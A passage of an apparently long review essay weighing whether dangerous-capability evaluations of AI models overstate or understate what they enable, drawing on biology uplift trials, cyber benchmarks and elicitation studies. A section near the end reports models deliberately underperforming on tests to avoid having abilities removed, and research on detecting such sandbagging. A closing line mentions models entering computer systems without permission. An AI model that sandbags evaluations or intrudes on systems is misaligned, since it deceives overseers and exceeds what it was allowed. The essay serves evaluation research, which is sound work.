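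| Wong and colleagues: sepsis alarm, outside hospital | one model | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 | 0.5 | 39–50% |
| *XAI2CSI*: Wi-Fi activities, new person | all three people | 88–98% | at most 65% | 20% | at most 66% |
| *FuseFi*: Wi-Fi activities, new person | average over eight people | 96.9% | 41.6% | about 17% | 31% |
| *XAI2CSI*: Wi-Fi activities, new room | all three rooms | 88–98% | at most 28% | 20% | at most 12% |

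Performance fell in every row, and the share of the original performance that remained ranged from 83% to about a tenth. The rows are well-known or convenient cases, so their average would not represent a typical loss. The Wi-Fi rows are also based on very few people and rooms, and CSI-Bench, which used a different dataset, gave about 50% for a new home.

How much accuracy a model loses seems to depend mostly on whether the new conditions change something it relied on. ResNet-50 loses fairly little accuracy on new photographs of the same kinds of object, but a new room changes almost every number a Wi-Fi model receives. No standard correction therefore works for every laboratory score. Since 81% of radiology algorithms lost performance on outside data, an engineer can expect some loss from the next algorithm, but still has to test it at the new hospital to find out whether the loss matters.

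## The case that dangerous capability evaluations overstate what models enable

A hospital can test a diagnostic model on its own patients, but evaluators can't test a dangerous capability in real use, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon. They use substitutes instead. The cheapest is a set of expert questions, on which AI models now do extremely well. Critics of these tests accept the scores but argue that a harmful project needs much more than correct answers, and that most people who had the answers would still be unable to finish it.

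After running the largest laboratory trial on the subject, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much models help with physical experiments.

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) suggests one reason to expect evaluations to overstate what models enable. Bengio and colleagues call AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems solve some very hard problems but still struggle with simpler things, such as recovering from basic errors in a long piece of work. Laboratory work often requires recovering from errors, which exam questions rarely test. They also report that several developers added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop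 biological weapons. If the tests overstate what models enable, some of those safeguards came earlier than they needed to.

Biology provides the best evidence, because researchers have measured both how well models answer questions and how much they help people do laboratory work.

### Scores in biology and chemistry

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories, and many of its questions include images. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing would be right 0.1% to 7% of the time. Expert virologists averaged 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any help they liked except colleagues and language models. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR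 (2026). In June 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 56% for its Claude Mythos 5 model, about two and a half times the experts' average.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts, mostly with PhDs, averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models overtook the biology experts in 2024 and by 2025 scored up to 60% higher than them, or about 61% of the marks. The institute also found models up to 90% better than experts at advising people whose experiments had gone wrong.

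A low score on such tests used to be reassuring, because a model that doesn't know the subject can give little help to someone who needs it. A high score is harder to interpret, because a dangerous project requires much more than this knowledge. METR points out that models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks can no longer help rule out danger.

### Contamination and how evaluators detect it

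Contamination can let a model recall answers that it could not have worked out. A developer can look for it by searching the training data for long runs of words from the test, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders, who can rarely see the data, can reword the questions and see whether the score drops. Some test designers put a unique string of characters in their files, so that a model able to reproduce the string has probably trained on them. Another method is to compare scores on questions published before and after the developer collected the training data. If a model gets 80% of the old questions right and only 60% of new ones that are equally hard, recall probably explains the difference, but it is difficult to show that the two sets are equally hard.

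Answers can also leak during the test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices answered questions from several benchmarks, and a few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. A model with a search tool could find them too.

Still, contamination probably explains little of the high scores in biology. The UK AI Security Institute wrote its own questions and kept them private. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 predict an unnamed property of unpublished RNA sequences, so the model could not have remembered the answers. It did better than 90% of the 57 people who had taken the same challenge. A biotechnology company had drawn most of them from the top of the American job market.

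### Questions that do part of the work

The way evaluators write questions is a more serious problem. An expert who writes a question has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the facts that matter and described them in the correct terms. A multiple-choice test also lists the right answer. A novice with a failed experiment has to do all of this alone, and may not realise that it has failed.

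In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) measured how well models do without this help. (LabBench is unrelated to LAB-Bench, an older set of multiple-choice questions.) They took 20 decisions from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. An AI agent received the records that existed just before each decision and had to choose the next step. They then marked each choice against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided.

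The best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, give or take seven or eight points. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the agents showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Exam questions contain many such hints, so a model can do very well on exams and still be a poor guide for someone who doesn't know what to ask.

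The 41% is probably an underestimate. Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed trivially, which made the test harder than a random sample of laboratory decisions. They also counted only the laboratory's own choice as correct, although another choice might have worked as well.

Images can give similar help. According to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026), existing benchmarks rely on charts and images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

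Exam questions also tend not to contain the mistaken assumptions that a novice's questions often will. When Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, expert graders found cases where the model developed a user's unworkable idea further without objecting.

### Work that text cannot do

Even with perfect advice, the user has to keep samples sterile, judge by eye whether cells look healthy, obtain equipment and materials, and wait for things to grow. Some of this work takes skills that people learn mainly by doing, which scientists call "tacit knowledge".

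These limits seem to affect professionals too. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Most of these researchers already have the training and equipment that a novice lacks, so something else about physical experiments must slow them down.

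### Novices at a computer

Uplift trials measure what a person achieves with a model, so they avoid some of the problems with exam questions. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 57 participants did all their work on a computer. They had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using several AI models and using internet search alone. The other 47 could program, and most did a single coding task, with or without models. The tasks came from eight benchmarks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

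Access to the models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the VCT, novices with internet search scored 5%, a score that lucky guessing might produce. Novices with models scored 28%, above the experts' 22%, and also beat experts on two of the other three benchmarks that had expert scores.

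However, novices with models usually did worse than the models alone. On a molecular biology test, novices with models scored 25%, while the models alone scored 49%. A model's own score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with its help, even when the task is entirely text.

The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher score to the back-and-forth between person and model. Participants also found questions from this benchmark and one other online, which could have helped them.

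On one long virology task, participants with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%, which is not a clear difference. Everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the models' help would otherwise have been in finding such papers. That would fit the idea that models mainly replace a literature search, but the result is weak evidence for it because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions and some models refused to help.

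The UK AI Security Institute found an effect of similar size when it asked non-experts to write a virology laboratory protocol. Those with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute had checked its marking scheme by trying some AI-written protocols in a real laboratory, so a "feasible" rating reflects more than convincing text. It doesn't show that the people who wrote the protocols could have carried them out.

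### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether novices could do the physical work. They ran their trial at Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

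Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but nobody taught them any laboratory technique or gave them a protocol. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which participants had used models. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

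| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% interval where published) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 |
| A typical task, estimated from all the results | varies | varies | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Five people completed the core tasks without models and four with them. Hong and colleagues made several comparisons of success among participants who attended about 35 or more sessions, and the only statistically significant difference was in cell culture. The last row comes from a statistical model that they fitted after seeing the data, which pools the tasks to make up for the small number of successes.

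Models did help people make progress. The group that had them was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes this as a positive trend that fell short of statistical significance.

The two groups of novices, at the computer and in the laboratory, used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain why the benefit was larger at the computer. Converting the cell culture figures to odds shows that models multiplied the odds of success there by about 1.8, compared with 4.16 on the computer-based questions. The comparison is rough because the people and tasks were different, but it suggests that much of the benefit did not carry over to laboratory work.

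Participants' opinions support the same conclusion. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The result surprised most of the experts who had tried to predict it. On average, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group to finish. METR reports that several people then lowered their estimates of the current risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would only double even if a future trial found that models made success five times as likely.

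### Objections to the laboratory trial

The trial was too small to show that models don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were far lower. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6% completion rate, or from about 2% to about 17%, so the trial doesn't rule out an increase that a developer would want to know about.

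Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, and a determined attacker would practise for longer than four hours. People who used models more heavily had 1.39 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, but the interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73, so the difference could easily be chance. This trial can't show how much evaluators miss through weak elicitation.

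In other ways the trial was easier than a real project. The laboratory was fully equipped, the right materials were in stock, and participants did not have to link the separate tasks into one continuous process. METR thinks nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect outside them.

The most damaging objection is that the models are out of date. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' conversations and notebooks to find out what had gone wrong. They looked at the task that required the most planning, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting bench work.

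Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. But many people had requested several items, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41% (12 of 29) rather than the apparent 21% (12 of 56).

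If a better model had given all 60 people a correct plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, both bad advice and a lack of manual skill held people back, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes.

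This finding supports the argument that question sets overstate what models enable, but it weakens the argument that the models pose little danger. Models that beat virologists on a benchmark gave novices wrong advice on a task that required no manual skill, so the benchmark overstated their usefulness in 2025. But developers can correct wrong advice, unlike a novice's poor manual skill, by training better models.

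### Trials with newer models

Human uplift trials by AI developers used to be rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July 2025 survey of seven developers, found that only Anthropic had reported one, with groups of eight to ten people. The trials published in 2026 are more informative, but they all end with a written plan.

The largest study comes from Amazon. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited 527 people with little or no training in the relevant science to plan fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used a model that Amazon had not yet released, some used only public tools, and some made a plan without the model, then revised it with the model the next day. Experts scored the plans without knowing who had used the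 model.

Gupta and colleagues looked separately at whether the model's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's and whether the plans improved. They counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans.

| Area | Model-assisted plans with expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
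|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | no |
| Radiological | 68% | yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | no |
| Biological | 19% | no |

The chemical and radiological rows are the most useful. The model's instruction was equally good in both areas but made a material difference in only one, so an evaluator who measured only the quality of the instructions could not have told them apart. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction is "a baseline capability, not a differentiator". After Amazon added safeguards for the radiological area, the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a repeat of the test.

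The "no" entries do not prove safety. The standard for material uplift is strict, so smaller improvements would not have counted, and in chemistry the revised plans did improve somewhat on the practical side. The scores are also experts' guesses about plans that nobody carried out.

Anthropic's trials used people with more training. In the trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. The marking scheme listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The Mythos Preview group's protocols were also significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best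 attempt had two critical errors.

By Anthropic's description, every one of these protocols would have failed. Reducing the fatal errors from 6.6 to 4.3 improves the document, but it doesn't change the outcome if the user follows the document exactly. This is also a reason for caution, because further improvements could make no difference until the last error disappears, and what people could do might then change suddenly. A capable user might also find and fix the last two errors by trial and error. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would leave a significant gap, because the procedure is hard for experts to carry out.

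The results for Mythos 5, from June 2026, are more mixed. Five teams of three non-specialists planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every plan. In chemistry, people with the model did significantly better than a group with only the internet, and their plans were plausible on paper, although practical problems with scale remained.

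A separate exercise on defending crops against a plant disease gave the strongest sign of expert-level help. Six biologists, three of them plant disease experts and three general microbiologists, each worked with a specialist in using language models. Two of the generalists' teams beat all three experts' teams, and graders estimated that work that took 16 hours would have taken about 73 working days without AI. This is hard to reconcile with the view that high test scores mean little. However, if the model had made no difference and all six teams had been equally good, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. No team worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate, and the product was again a written plan.

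In August 2026 Anthropic said, based on its own capability assessments, that a later model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning capabilities they could not find elsewhere. No laboratory trial of novices with a model from 2026 appears to have been published, so it isn't known how much of that uplift would carry over to laboratory work.

Novices are also only one kind of attacker. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, wants evaluators to say which attackers they have in mind, as CSIS does. An evaluation can overstate the danger from one group while understating it from another. A lack of manual skills held back Active Site's participants, but a trained team already has those skills, so better advice might help it more. METR considers trials with expert teams essential but much harder to run, since experts are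 harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

Repeating the novice trial would be simpler. METR estimates that the first one cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it estimates for LAB-Bench. It suggests running such trials about every six months. In its view, the main obstacle is finding people who can organise them.

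## The case that dangerous capability evaluations understate what models can do

A skilled user with months to experiment may get more from a model than any evaluator did, even if a novice gets less than its exam scores suggest. Other users can then copy whatever works. People who think evaluations understate the danger therefore treat a score as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that AI developers' published results substantially, and sometimes massively, understated what their models could do. Some developers left out important tools, or recorded a failure when the model gave up early or put its answer in the wrong format. Users can fix all of these problems. Stein-Perlman called these examples cherry-picked, because developers published too little for a systematic check. *Frontier Lag*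 (2026) similarly argues that a score published without details of the elicitation describes a test set-up rather than a model.

### Two gaps from 2024 and 2025

The best-known gap began with *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta. In some of them, a model had to exploit a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. The model received the program's source code and had to reply with an input that would trigger the flaw, without writing out any reasoning or running any code. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence.

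Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, repeated the tests with a system called Naptime. It let the model reason at length, browse the code, run Python and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. Software then checked whether each attempt had worked.

| Model | Meta's prompt, one attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, ten attempts |
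|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 |

The well-known rise from 5% to 100% compares Meta's figure for GPT-4 Turbo with the last column. Most of the rise came from better tools and room to reason, which brought the model's score to 0.71 in a single attempt. Extra attempts with Meta's prompt earned only partial credit. The two weaker models gained little from the tools, partly because the prompt left out that they had to exploit a flaw. Adding one sentence with this information raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 0.26 to 0.72 over 20 attempts.

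Better elicitation can also inflate a score. On a second group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 over 20 attempts, but some of the programs had an unintended weakness that made them much easier to crash. When Glazunov and Brand removed that weakness, the score fell to 0.55.

GPT-4 Turbo wasn't dangerous, even with a perfect score. Every program in the tests contained a flaw, but much of a security researcher's work is finding out where to look. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools would have to improve substantially before they made a difference to that work. Meta's conclusion may well have been right in 2024, but its test was too weak to support it.

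The second gap is in scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. A model scores 0 if it only matches the starting solution it is given, and 1 if it matches an expert's solution. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on four of the tasks. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic had measured the previous model at 0.21, while METR had measured it at 0.51. If the scores are comparable, changing the evaluator made about ten times as much difference as changing the model.

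Anthropic warned against comparing its scores directly with METR's because the two used different infrastructure. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Stein-Perlman criticised Anthropic for not explaining the difference, but described METR's way of reporting as complicated and admitted not having investigated it. The gap between the scores is therefore weaker evidence than the gap in Meta's tests, where the same researchers ran both versions. However, *Frontier Lag* cites 2024 work by METR in which elicitation made more difference than the model version on some agent tasks.

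Both gaps have closed, since evaluators now commonly give models tools and room to reason. The dispute is now about how many attempts and how much computing a test should allow.

### One attempt or fifty

If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at a task, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success (pass@50) is about 92%. An evaluator who ran the task once would probably record a failure.

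The formula assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose a model scores 5% on a test because it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the other 19. Fifty attempts at each task would leave its score at 5%.

A single-attempt average doesn't show how many tasks a model could solve with repeated attempts. Anthropic's threshold for one set of 42 hard software tasks was an average success rate of 50%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 23%. With ten attempts at each task, it would still solve only 23% of them if it succeeded on the same tasks every time, but would solve about 93% at least once if it had a 23% chance on every task.

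The formula also assumes that somebody can recognise a success. An attacker breaking into a server can usually tell when an attempt has worked, but a novice with 50 different laboratory protocols doesn't know which one is right, and trying them all could take years.

Models can also lose a good result that a person watching would have saved. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made a training program more than seven times as efficient, then broke it and ended with a worse program than it started with.

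Developers have differed in how many attempts they allow a model. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because someone could probably raise a 10% success rate a good deal with little effort. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic and OpenAI later allowed only one attempt on AI research tasks. Google DeepMind originally did the same and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of this kind. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it rose to about 0.72.

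### Scores that rise with the budget

The best measurements from 2026 come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with far more computing than usual. They measured computing in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and they summarised their earlier work when it grew too long to process at once.

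| Benchmark | Usual budget in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

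The two large gains have published margins of error of 10 or 11 points either way, and the FrontierMath result is based on only twelve problems. HealthBench is the clearest case where a bigger budget barely helped, with more than 600 times the usual number of tokens adding almost nothing.

Token budgets matter in software too. The table shows small gains there, but it measures only gains beyond the large budgets evaluators already use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

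Some of the steadiest gains from larger token budgets have been in cybersecurity. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens but might score 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a developer's threshold. McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models tested on AISI's short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

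A fixed token budget lowers scores most on long tasks. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A model limited to 2.5 million tokens may therefore fail a ten-hour task because it runs out, even if its approach was right.

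AISI measured the effect by estimating how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from about two hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI acknowledges that the lower limit understates what models can do, but has still used it to compare them because without it they succeed too often for the length to be calculated. The lower limit is reasonable for tracking progress, but the two-hour figure would be a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

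Larger token budgets also tend to help newer models more. Over the year before AISI's study, the length of task the best models could complete grew about 60% faster with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. An evaluator who never changes the budget may therefore understate what the best models can do by more each year.

When McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, they found the opposite trend. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and three of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten attempts than with one.

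Part of the measured growth depends on help that users may not have. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. With this feedback, repeated submissions added 25 points on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 9 when the model had to judge its own answers. The researchers also gave credit if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks.

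### The Capability Frontier

Users can also switch between models, but most benchmarks score each model alone. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. They estimated how well someone would do if they always knew which model was best for each question.

Picking the best model after seeing the results favors models that got lucky. Suppose all 21 models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten runs each, the luckiest will typically have about eight right answers, so it will seem to have an 80% chance. Fowler and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how the apparent advantage shrinks as the number of runs increases, then projecting where it would settle. On average, the correction lowered the estimate only from 89.4% to 88.8%, but on one coding benchmark the estimate fell from 53.6% to 49.1%.

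After the correction, choosing the best model for each question raised average accuracy from 82.4% to 88.8%. Fowler and colleagues report this as a 54% reduction in errors. They calculated the reduction for each benchmark and then averaged, so benchmarks on which models already made few errors count as much as hard ones. The average error rate fell by 36%, from 17.6% to 11.2%.

The paper's larger figure, an 82% reduction in errors, comes from also giving each model ten attempts and using a judge that picks out any correct answer without error or cost. This raises average accuracy to 95.2%. The 82% is the share of errors removed, although the paper's subtitle describes it as the share of model performance that benchmarks miss.

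Much of the result depends on the perfect judge. One of the benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, consists of science questions with four options each. Even a model that guessed at random would score about 94% if it had ten tries at each question and a perfect judge picked out the right answer. The average cost per question also rose from $0.17 to $9.34, although Fowler and colleagues think a system that stopped at the first correct answer would cost less.

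Terminal-Bench 2.0 is more relevant to dangerous capabilities because its tasks involve working on a computer and software can check the result. The best single model solved 40.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best model for each task raised this to 49.0%, and adding ten attempts and the perfect judge raised it to 74.2%, at about $123 per task. The researchers all have ties to Martian, which develops software for choosing between models, so they have an interest in large gains. The range from 41% to 74% still gives a useful idea of how far a single-model, single-run score can understate what models can do.

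### Refusals and short access

Suppose a model refuses 40% of the tasks in a test and solves half of the rest. It scores 30%, but it might solve 50% for somebody who got past the refusals. Anthropic therefore ran its cybersecurity tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on both the public version and a version not trained to refuse.

Outside testers can't always do this. Charnock and colleagues point out that when testers have to wait for the public release, the model's safeguards may hide its real ability. Limits on the number of requests can also leave testers with too few runs for a statistically sound result.

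Deeper access and more time can make evaluations more accurate. A tester who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words gets a less noisy measurement than one who sees only the chosen word. A tester with full access can fine-tune the model, which sometimes brings out abilities that no prompt does. More time lets testers design new methods and repeat runs that failed because of a bug. Charnock and colleagues expect better access to reduce overestimates as well as underestimates.

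Developers have reason to withhold fine-tuning access from testers. A tester who can fine-tune a model may learn how to defeat its safeguards, and a leak would give attackers that knowledge. Charnock and colleagues think that precautions common in other industries, such as controlled interfaces and legal agreements, could probably contain this risk.

Evaluators find it hard to be independent of developers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but relies on companies for access and tokens. It assessed models from DeepSeek and Qwen without those companies' involvement, which was possible because anyone can download the models.

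### When a model recognises the test

More time and tokens won't reveal an ability that a model deliberately withholds. To withhold it, the model would first have to recognise that it was being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group and 0.5 for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since, so current ones may well do better.

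Most models have no evident reason to fail a test on purpose, and one that recognises a test might even try harder. But *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) found that some models did worse at arithmetic after reading that a high score would lead developers to remove their abilities. The researchers had designed the situation to give the models a motive, so the result shows that models can underperform deliberately but doesn't establish that this is common.

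Its effect on a low score is easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. The test detects the ability 90% of the time if it exists and never gives a false alarm. After a low score, the chance that the model has the ability is

0.30 × 0.10 ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 4%

Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a capable model would hold back. The test detects the ability only 72% of the time, and a low score leaves a chance of

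0.30 × 0.28 ÷ (0.30 × 0.28 + 0.70) ≈ 11%

The evaluator has almost three times as much reason to worry, even though the score is just as low. A small budget or a poor prompt also makes a low score weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. A high score is still good evidence that the model has the ability, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

Fine-tuning is one possible remedy. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) tested it on models they had trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. They fine-tuned the models without the password. A few good examples of a task were often enough to restore the full ability, and training on one task often restored abilities on others too. Rewarding correct answers, without giving any examples, also often restored the ability.

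*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025) describes a more realistic investigation, in which one team trained some models to underperform and another tried to identify them. The second team could not do so reliably. Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the underperforming models' abilities, but it sometimes improved ordinary models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been trained to underperform.

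The reason the score rose may not matter for a safety decision, since anyone who can fine-tune the model can get the ability. The harder problem is that researchers created the underperformance in these experiments with fairly little extra training, which more training may easily undo. Fine-tuning might work less well on a model that learned to underperform in some other way. Many outside testers also can't fine-tune the models they test.

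### After release

A model can become more useful after it has been evaluated. In Naptime, for example, Glazunov and Brand raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by giving it new tools. Users can also fine-tune some models for a particular job, much as an installer adapts a sensing model to a new room. As prices fall, a hobbyist may also be able to afford a level of use that only a large organisation can afford this year.

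Developers can allow for this by acting before a model reaches the level that worries them. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the company's early-warning threshold for cybersecurity. DeepMind took this to mean that revisions over the next few months could bring the model to the critical level. Such a margin works only if the original score was reasonably accurate, because the warning could come too late if weak elicitation had hidden much of the model's ability.

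### Would anyone try this hard?

Critics reply that an evaluator who tries too hard can overstate what a model can do. A team of specialists with custom tools, millions of tokens and an answer key may get results that no ordinary user would. Fine-tuning on examples of a task can give a model new abilities as well as reveal ones it already had. A score based on expert elicitation would be weak evidence of what novices, like those in Active Site's laboratory trial, could do with the model.

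This objection is weak when it rests on the cost of computing. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. If a model succeeds 5% of the time at $10 per attempt, a success costs $200 on average, which is trivial for a criminal group and affordable for many individuals.

Lack of skill is a bigger obstacle, but it may be temporary. Few people could have built Naptime, but many could use a similar system if somebody published one. The answer key is harder to replace. McFadyen and colleagues consider feedback on correctness most realistic where users can check answers themselves, for instance by running code, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Heavy elicitation is therefore a fair guide to what attackers could do on a computer, but it can exaggerate what they could do with advice they cannot check.

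How hard an evaluator should try to elicit a capability depends on which attackers the test is meant to represent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy of basing elicitation on the resources of the attackers it has in mind. The reviewers approved, but gave the policy only 75% on this point, partly because it doesn't specify those resources, which could range from an afternoon that a lone novice might put in before giving up to the millions of dollars a state could spend on a single target.

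## Evidence from cybersecurity and autonomous software work

In software, unlike in biology, evaluators can compare test scores with real events. Programmers use AI models for work every day, and in 2026 some models entered computer systems without permission. Models turned out less useful for ordinary programming and research than their scores suggested, but one of the break-ins involved abilities that the standard tests didn't measure.

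### METR's time horizon

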